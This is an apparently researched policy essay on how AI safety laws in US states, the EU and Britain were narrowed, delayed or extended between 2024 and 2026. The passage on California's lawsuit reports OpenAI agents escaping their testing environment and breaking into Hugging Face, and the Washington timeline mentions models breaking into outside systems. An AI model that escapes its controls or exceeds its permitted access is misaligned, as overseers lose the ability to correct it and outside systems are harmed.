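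One definition became stricter. The earlier draft counted an event as catastrophic if it killed or seriously injured more than 100 people. After Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned that number in a hearing, legislators lowered it to 50.

SB 53 still requires more than disclosure. A large developer must follow the safety plan it publishes and can face a penalty if it doesn't. But the developer writes the plan itself and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

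Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back their safety programmes, so a duty that requires little change from a careful company today could still matter later.

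The business groups thanked Wiener for the late amendments but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. They wanted at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty, and they called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error".

The part of SB 53 meant to help innovation is also modest. The bill sets up a group of 14 experts and representatives to write a plan for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, and then disband. Even the group will form only if legislators fund it. Wiener listed CalCompute alongside the duties on developers when he argued that the bill would show that "safety does not stifle success".

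A spokesperson for Wiener said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all joined discussions about the changes. Wiener's staff couldn't explain individual edits, so it is unclear whether the argument about innovation led to the removal of SB 53's audit requirement, or whether companies simply had enough influence to remove a requirement they disliked.

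### New York adopts much of California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the original duties. Developers had to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, give the protocols to the authorities, review them each year, and disclose safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

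The bill was stronger than SB 53 in other ways too. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could inspect redacted parts of safety plans unless federal law protected them. Companies also had to report incidents that gave evidence of "an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the Public Press suggested that New York's bill might have withstood lobbying by AI companies better.

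In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in the next session. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, legislators introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026, and she signed the amendment on 27 March. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. This procedure gives a governor a great deal of power over a bill's content, because she can threaten a veto to get changes that legislators did not choose when they first voted.

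Hochul's stated objection was mainly that the bill was unclear. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This objection concerns the burden on companies, but it is narrower than Newsom's warning about curtailing innovation. Legislators could in principle have addressed it by defining the duties more precisely without making them lighter.

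New York replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The original bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The amended law uses California's definition of a frontier model and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, reserves additional duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also lowers the penalties but leaves the main transparency duties largely intact.

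Another change helps companies whose models other people have modified. Under the agreement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with such a model may explain the limits of what it knows. The business groups in California had asked for SB 53 to go further and state that a developer had no obligations for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.

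New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while California usually allows 15 days. New York also created an office to receive the reports and gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. California, by contrast, reduced rulemaking power while drafting SB 53. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but under the signed version another department can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

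### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered high-risk systems rather than frontier models. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software unlawfully treats people worse because of race, age or another protected characteristic. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination. The businesses also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact, review it every year, and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

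Trade groups urged Governor Jared Polis to reject the bill, arguing that it would inhibit innovation. He signed it in May 2024 "with reservations". Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he wanted people to use the time before it took effect to ensure that it "does not hamper development and expansion of new technologies in Colorado". Polis was asking for changes to protect innovation before anyone had observed the law's effects. This is close to what the narrowing hypothesis predicts, although he was answering trade groups that had presented safety and innovation as a trade-off.

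Attempts to amend Colorado's AI law failed during the regular 2025 session. Legislators later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*, 2026). In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that parts of the law violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department asked to join the case, as part of wider federal pressure on state AI laws. Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce the original law that summer. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

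Four days later, legislators introduced SB 26-189 to replace the law, and Polis signed it on 14 May. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy campaign group, says the new law dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. These were the duties meant to stop a company from using a discriminatory system in the first place.

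Most of what remains helps people find out about a decision or challenge it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires businesses to tell people when they are dealing with software that materially influences important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the person can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking legal action. Texas allows the same period, and business groups tried but failed to get it in California.

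Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that the new law still lets people sue under existing anti-discrimination law, and that both the developer and the business using the software may be liable. The new law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of the software. But a lawsuit comes after someone has lost a job or a loan, and many people may never suspect that software treated them unfairly, although the notices should help with that.

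The replacement was far more popular with legislators. In 2024 the original bill passed its final votes by 28 to 7 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House. The new one passed by 34 to 1 and 57 to 6. Democratic Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, told CBS News that the first "was pretty aggressive" and that the effort "was always about not hurting AI, because it is a great tool" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). He was still using the compatibility frame after the strictest duties were gone.

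The lawsuit and the court order probably made the replacement more urgent, but they can't be the whole explanation, since legislators had been trying to amend the law for a year before xAI sued. Polis's concern about new technologies was even older. The lawsuit also specifically challenged the discrimination rules, which gave legislators a legal reason to remove some of the duties that companies considered too burdensome.

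Lobbying over the new law's content continued after Polis signed it. In August 2026 Weiser's office published draft rules that clarify, among other things, when software "materially influences" a decision. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the office was considering both a low and a high threshold. A high threshold would let a business avoid many of the law's duties by showing that its software played only a small part in the decision.

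Weiser's office said in October that it would at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that such a statement doesn't bind the office and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. It asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC and two other groups pressed for stronger rules. As of 20 November, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), which describes it as narrower than the 2024 act but still significant for the businesses it covers.

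### Virginia's veto

Virginia's HB 2094 would have created nearly the same duties as Colorado's original law. It would have required developers of high-risk systems to document the systems' uses and limits, and businesses using them to assess their impact and adopt a risk management programme. The legislature passed the bill in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025) notes that people saw the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's law. For example, it presumed that developers were complying if they followed the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

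Youngkin wrote that he supported "responsible governance" of AI, but that the bill would harm job creation, business investment and the availability of new technology. He warned that it "risks turning back the clock on Virginia's economic growth" (Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025)). He gave no estimate of these harms. He cited the state's success in helping to launch 10,000 start-ups as evidence of what it might lose, but this doesn't show that the bill would damage the economy.

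Youngkin objected that the bill would be especially hard on small firms without large legal departments. The bill had no exemption for them, but legislators could easily have added a revenue threshold, as California later did in SB 53. That might not have been enough, because Youngkin also argued that existing laws already protected consumers and that the whole approach was too rigid for a fast-moving industry.

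*Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future* (Levi and Ridgway, 2025) suggests that a Republican governor's veto of a Democratic legislature's bill may be a sign that AI regulation is becoming more partisan. Party matters less in California, New York and Colorado, where Governors Newsom, Hochul and Polis, all Democrats, each vetoed or sought to change a bill from a Democratic-controlled legislature.

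Levi and Ridgway also report a criticism largely unrelated to innovation, that Virginia's HB 2094 would have produced a lot of documents with little practical effect. If that is right, Colorado lost less than the list of removed duties suggests. Nobody can check, because Virginia's duties never became law and Colorado's never took effect. There is also no evidence of how much these duties would have reduced innovation.

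### The texts compared

The table compares earlier and later versions of the main provisions. It leaves out Virginia because the veto ended every provision of HB 2094.

| Provision | Earlier text | Later text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California: SB 1047 to SB 53 as signed** | | | |
| Ability to turn models off | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| State board to oversee frontier models | Created | Not created | Dropped |
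| Access to unredacted safety plans | Attorney general | No official | Dropped |
| **California: SB 53 in summer 2025 to SB 53 as signed** | | | |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Weakened |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | Not required | Dropped |
| Reports of stolen model weights | Required even if nobody was hurt | Only after death or injury | Weakened |
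| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Only employees in safety roles | Weakened |
| **New York: RAISE Act as passed to RAISE Act as amended** | | | |
| Main transparency duties | Required | Largely the same | Kept |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Set by computing power and training cost | Set by computing power and revenue above $500 million | Weakened |
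| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | Kept |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | Lower | Weakened |
| Office to receive reports, under a regulator that can make rules | Not created | Created | Added |
| **Colorado: 2024 act to SB 26-189** | | | |
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Required | Not required | Dropped |
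| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required | Dropped |
| Notice that software is influencing a decision | Required | Required, but later | Kept, postponed |
| Correction of data and human review | Required | Required, but later | Kept, postponed |

Six of the seven dropped provisions would have made companies change how they worked or let outsiders check on them. The seventh, in Colorado, would have required companies to report discrimination to the attorney general. The surviving provisions mostly require companies to give people information, although Colorado also kept the right to ask for human review.

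The labels hide some differences. "Weakened" covers both a tenfold cut in California's penalty and a change in who counts as a large developer in New York, which may affect few companies. "Kept" is a generous label for Colorado's human review. The 2024 act offered an appeal with human review where technically feasible, and the new version's usefulness will depend on what the final rules count as "meaningful" review. No label covers provisions that became stricter, such as SB 53's lower casualty threshold.

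Both the narrowing and the no-effect hypotheses predict this pattern. Colorado comes closest to favouring narrowing, because Polis asked for a law that didn't hamper technology and legislators then removed the strictest duties, but the lawsuit came between the two events. In California, Newsom mentioned innovation in his veto message but didn't object to audits, and nobody explained why audits were later dropped from SB 53. In New York, Hochul mainly objected to vague wording.

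### A first step or a retreat

Supporters of the surviving laws can argue that a modest law is easier to build on than a vetoed bill. Legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, called transparency "evidence-generating policy", meaning companies' reports can help legislators decide what to regulate next. New York's regulator may be able to tighten some requirements without a new law.

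Independent assessment has returned to California in a weaker form. On 9 September 2026 Newsom approved SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system for independent organisations to assess AI models (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, said the law carried out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's experts. According to CIO Dive, Newsom signed it together with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

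SB 813 also became milder before Newsom signed it. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. The final law instead puts the voluntary assessment system under an existing agency. Careless developers can ignore voluntary assessments, so SB 813 doesn't replace the audits removed from SB 53. But auditors could use the system to train and test their methods, which would make a mandatory law easier to write.

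Illinois went further. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker has signed, requires annual independent audits, 葉 reports. This is the best evidence for the first-step view, because Illinois adopted a stricter requirement after two other states had settled for transparency. It doesn't prove that the milder laws helped, since Illinois legislators might have required audits anyway.

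New York is better evidence of a retreat. Both chambers had passed a stronger bill, with higher fines and wider incident reporting, but the final law copied much of California's SB 53, which legislators had weakened in the weeks before it passed. SB 53 also stops California cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

How much protection each state gained or lost depends on the starting point. SB 1047 never became law, so SB 53 gave Californians protections they had not had before. Colorado's 2024 act did become law, and legislators removed duties weeks before companies had to meet them. But because that act never took effect, Coloradans will also have more protection in January 2027 than they previously had in practice. Whether they would have been better off with the original act depends on whether it could have survived the lawsuit.

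OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, an attack that shows where disclosure rules can fall short. California sued OpenAI over it in November. The front of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit could still include a claim based on SB 53, because the state can use its unfair competition law against conduct that other laws forbid.

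SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. If a model escapes its developer's control but injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the law seems to require a report only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe by doing so. The RAISE Act as first passed would probably have covered the attack more clearly, because it included incidents where developers lost control of a model or a model acted without a user's request, if these showed an increased risk of critical harm.

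Even a broader reporting duty would have depended on OpenAI noticing the attack. According to the complaint, the company says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their testing environment. An independent auditor might have found the weak monitoring earlier, although the audits that legislators removed from SB 53 wouldn't have begun until 2030.

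## How the innovation case changed AI law in the EU and the UK

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, the same year as Colorado's law, and both laws set heavy duties for high-risk systems. Under the EU's act, companies that sell these systems must document how they work, check the data behind them and make sure people can oversee them. Shortly before the duties in each law were due to start, Colorado removed most of its duties, while the EU kept nearly all of its own but postponed them by a year or more.

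Britain had no comparable law to cut back. Its government adopted what it called a "pro-innovation approach" in 2023, and in December 2026 it still opposed a law that would require independent tests of frontier models.

### What the EU kept and what it changed

The changes came through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 as part of its programme to simplify EU law. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, reached a deal on 7 May 2026, about a week after earlier talks broke down. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

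The table follows the main provisions from the 2024 Act through the original proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), to the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It also draws on a comparison by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

| Provision | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law | Label |
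|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | From August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and by December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | From August 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision, and by August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 | Postponed |
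| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | From August 2026 | From February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 | Postponed |
| Staff training in AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies support it, with no set level | Weakened |
| Public registration of systems that a company judges exempt from the high-risk duties | Required | Not required | Required, with fewer details | Weakened |
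| Duties for general-purpose AI models | From August 2025 | Still apply | Still apply | Kept |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | None | From 2 December 2026 | Added |
| AI Office's powers to inspect and fine companies over AI systems | Limited | Wider | Wider still | Added |

The Parliament and the Council kept weaker versions of two duties, on training and registration, that the Commission had wanted to remove. They also made the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. A law meant to reduce burdens therefore also strengthened enforcement against some of the biggest companies.

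Some changes are harder to label. The final law lets many more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in AI. That weakens a privacy protection but could reduce discrimination. The law also moves AI in machinery out of most of the Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, and whether the change is a postponement or a cut depends on what it writes.

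The 16-month delay will permanently exempt some products from the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The original Act already exempted most high-risk systems that went on sale before the duties began, unless the maker later changed the design significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the cut-off for uses such as hiring has now moved to December 2027. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to private employers without ever meeting the duties.

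### Late standards and competitiveness

EU officials gave two main reasons for the Omnibus. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and Europe needed lighter rules to compete.

A standard turns a general duty, such as keeping a system accurate, into specific steps. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the Act. They may comply without one, but they have to work out the steps themselves and risk a regulator disagreeing. Missing standards therefore made the August 2026 deadline expensive and uncertain to meet. Many governments had also failed to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties.

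These problems could explain the delay without any general worry about competitiveness. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) says the original deadline was widely considered unworkable for industry. To justify the new dates, the law cites late standards, delays in setting up authorities, and higher costs. It cites innovation to justify other provisions, such as wider testing of AI in real-world conditions, but not the new dates.

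But late standards didn't make a delay this long inevitable. The official explanation also lists late guidance, some of which the Commission was supposed to write. EU institutions and governments were partly responsible for the problem they then cited as a reason to change the law.

Late standards also can't explain why the package changed the rules on staff training, or why it gave companies of up to 749 employees some of the concessions that smaller firms already had. These changes fit a campaign that began earlier. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the Omnibus to October 2024, when EU leaders called for a response to two reports on Europe's economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The next month they called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission went on to propose ten packages, on subjects as varied as farming and chemicals, where AI standards were irrelevant.

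The industry association DIGITALEUROPE had been calling for a simpler AI Act since early 2025. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026) treated the delay as a first step, after which legislators could assess whether the Act worked and where to improve it. Companies would have had less reason to ask for further changes if they had only needed time to read the standards.

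Late standards and competitiveness overlap as reasons for postponing the duties in the Commission's proposal, which warned that late standards would raise costs and slow innovation. Once the standards are ready, only the objection to the cost of the duties themselves remains. If the standards arrive in time and legislators postpone the duties again, competitiveness will be a better explanation than late standards.

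The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, but it did not estimate how many new products or how much investment would follow. It skipped a formal impact assessment, saying there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That claim is hard to accept, since the Parliament and the Council soon replaced the proposal's timetable with a different one.

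### Why Parliament chose fixed dates

Under the Commission's timetable, companies would not have known when the high-risk duties would begin until the Commission announced that enough support was available. They might then have had only six months to prepare. Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, recommended fixed dates in their report for "legal certainty and predictability". The Council also wanted fixed dates.

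They chose the latest dates the Commission's proposal allowed. If the Commission had announced on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties for hiring software would have started on 1 July 2027 under its plan. They now start five months later. Parliament gave up the chance of an earlier start in exchange for a date that companies and regulators could plan around.

Fixed dates also give company experts, who help write the standards, less reason to work slowly. Under the Commission's plan, slow work would have postponed their employers' duties, at least until the final deadline. Now it leaves those companies less time to prepare. But if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027, this time with a precedent for delay.

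### How a new ban helped the law pass

The ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, was not in the Commission's proposal. It followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot, Grok. In late December 2025 xAI added an image-editing feature, and users began making sexual images of real women and girls. Researchers at the nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that users made at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. In March the Commission confirmed that EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such images, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

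The ban covers apps designed for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

The clearest evidence that the ban helped the Omnibus pass comes from the Council, where France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the Omnibus unless it included the ban, according to The Next Web. They could have blocked it on their own, because EU voting rules let four governments block a law if their countries have more than 35% of the EU's population, and these four have about 46%.

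In Parliament, the ban on nudification tools helped centrist parties agree on the package. McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, had raised the issue of these tools when he took charge of the legislation, Gript reports. After the committees backed the package by 101 votes to 9 in March, he said he was glad that the compromise was acceptable to "at least the centrist parties" and that it included the ban (European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, stressed competitiveness, saying Europe should "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products".

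Kokalari and McNamara also presented the final law differently. Before the vote in June, Kokalari told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. She mentioned the ban on child sexual abuse material at the end. McNamara said the law extended some deadlines while "strengthening protections where possible", and that he was proud Parliament had fought for the ban. Supporters of lighter rules and of stronger protection could both claim success.

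The law passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 114 of the 129 Social Democrats who took part voted for it, as did 35 of the 46 Greens. If both groups had voted entirely against it and nobody else had changed sides, it would still have passed by 274 to 226. The ban therefore wasn't strictly necessary for a majority. But without the centre-left, the conservatives would have depended on groups further to the right, which mostly abstained because they wanted deeper cuts.

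The ban may also have made it easier for the right to win other concessions. Caroli argues that the left used its political capital on the ban, which freed the right to concentrate on helping industry. Parliament's negotiators then tried to move all twelve groups of regulated products out of the Act's main requirements, with support from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. Most governments resisted, and only machinery was moved.

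The ban shows that legislators can add a strict rule even while trying to reduce burdens on companies. It responded to a visible harm, and it probably costs little for companies whose image generators already have good safeguards. Assita Kanko, of the right-wing ECR group, called it "a small step for businesses and a giant step for women" (ECR Group). Her group still mostly abstained on the full package, so presenting the ban as compatible with business interests helped defend it but did not win many votes for the law.

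### Did the delay save the Act or weaken it?

Supporters of the Omnibus say it made the Act workable. If the duties had started in August 2026, companies would have spent money guessing how to comply, and many countries would have had no authority ready to check the results. A chaotic start could have strengthened calls to repeal the duties. Caroli calls the process a qualified success and finds the core requirements "substantively unchanged". The Renew statement *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to "nudifiers"* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) claims that the law raises the standard of protection.

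The claim that lighter rules won't harm safety reverses the compatibility frame. The new ban does increase protection against sexual images, but it doesn't help someone rejected by a badly tested hiring system in 2027, before the high-risk duties start.

In November 2025, before the Commission published its reforms, more than 100 civil society organisations argued in an open letter that it was dismantling protections in the name of technical streamlining. Their criticism covered the whole digital package, including changes to data protection law that legislators are still considering. *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reports that experts and members of Parliament regretted a retreat from rules the EU had adopted only a year earlier. *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that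 when Parliament debated the final text, the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and hadn't needed to reopen the Act.

The critics are right that the Omnibus reduced protection, since the delay permanently exempts some systems and the training duty is now weaker. But "dismantling" is too strong a word for the changes to the AI Act. Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools* lists important provisions that survived, including energy reporting and the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights.

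Whether the delay saved the Act depends on whether the duties start in December 2027. The narrowing hypothesis predicts further cuts or delays, while the workability argument predicts that companies will accept the duties once they have standards to follow. So far the texts fit both, because legislators postponed the costliest duties but kept most of them.

### The liability law that failed

The EU dropped a related proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had put forward in September 2022. It would have made it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. That presumption would have helped people who couldn't see how a system had reached its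 decision.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among the legislators in its work programme. This was the same week as JD Vance's Paris speech. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the Financial Times that the withdrawal was not a response to American pressure and was meant to boost competitiveness by cutting red tape.

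Virkkunen's explanation supports the view that the innovation argument helped end the proposal. But the proposal had made little progress in more than two years, and some governments doubted that they needed it after the EU updated its general product liability law in 2024. That law covers software and will apply to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury and damaged property, but not for discrimination or a wrongly refused loan. The withdrawal therefore left the biggest gap for people harmed by the kinds of high-risk systems covered by the rules that the Omnibus later postponed.

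### Britain's missing AI law

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, under the powers they already had, and left open the possibility of later requiring them to consider the principles. The government used both the innovation and safety frames, arguing that good regulation could build trust in AI but that introducing rigid legal requirements too early could hold back innovation.

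Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July but didn't introduce a bill. In 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The newspaper later reported that they wanted a broader bill that also covered the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

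By September 2026 Britain still had no general AI law. A government spokesperson conceded that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

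That month the government did propose one significant power. A clause it added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). This power is weaker than requiring every frontier model to be tested before release, but the clause shows that ministers were willing to seek legal powers over AI when they could present them as part of cybersecurity.

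The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. In November its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, require incident reports or stop a dangerous system. The committee relied mainly on a compatibility frame, arguing that Britain can benefit from AI only if people use it widely, and that they won't if they don't trust it.

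The government instead put international agreement first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree common standards before introducing its own AI law. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. He also argued that Britain is limited in what it can achieve alone because the United States and China dominate frontier development (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

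Reynolds's argument is about access to innovation, not about how fast companies develop new models. It has some basis, since Meta withheld an AI model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation there. But that dispute was largely about personal data, and it doesn't show that a developer would leave the British market to avoid a safety test.

The pro-innovation frame probably delayed a law in 2023 and 2024, when the government gave it as a reason to wait. It is a weaker explanation for what followed. Labour won office promising binding rules but still produced no bill. American policy, the copyright dispute and disagreement about the bill's scope could each have delayed it. Reynolds's fear of losing access would apply under any frame, because it comes from Britain's dependence on foreign developers.

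## Lobbying, incidents and elections in Washington

American policy, which may have helped delay Britain's AI bill, changed sharply. In July 2025 the White House wanted fewer rules for AI companies. By December 2026 it had given developers of frontier models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). California had dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 only 15 months earlier.

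People who doubt that frames matter would attribute this reversal to interests and events, such as lobbying, security incidents and elections. The dates help test that explanation, because a decision can't be a response to a later event.

| Date | What happened | Main argument or power used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | States must be able to protect people |
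| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which calls for fewer rules | America is in a race for global dominance |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | State rules hold companies back |
| Early June 2026 | Trump orders a system of government access to top models before release | Cooperation is voluntary, with no licensing |
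| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models | Export controls, a national security power |
| July to September 2026 | Companies disclose that their models broke into outside systems, and members of Congress propose new bills | Developers are losing control of AI |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | In ads about technology, mostly the cost of living and Big Tech's influence |

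### From state laws to a withdrawn model

Supporters of the moratorium said that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the move to strike it, replied that states had to be able to protect their citizens until Congress did. The Senate struck the moratorium 99 to 1, but not all 99 senators opposed it. Its main champion, Senator Ted Cruz, also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

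The White House then pursued the same goal without Congress. The AI Action Plan called for discouraging state AI rules, and the December order set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order couldn't repeal a state law, but the Justice Department later asked to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law. Congress was more willing to act on narrower problems. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Congress passed a defence bill that covered how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, and a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children.

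In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after the announcement. Until then, Bullock writes, the administration had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and had mostly dealt with the subject by trying to preempt state safety laws.

Trump's June order asked companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Within days, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's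 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

### National security as a third frame

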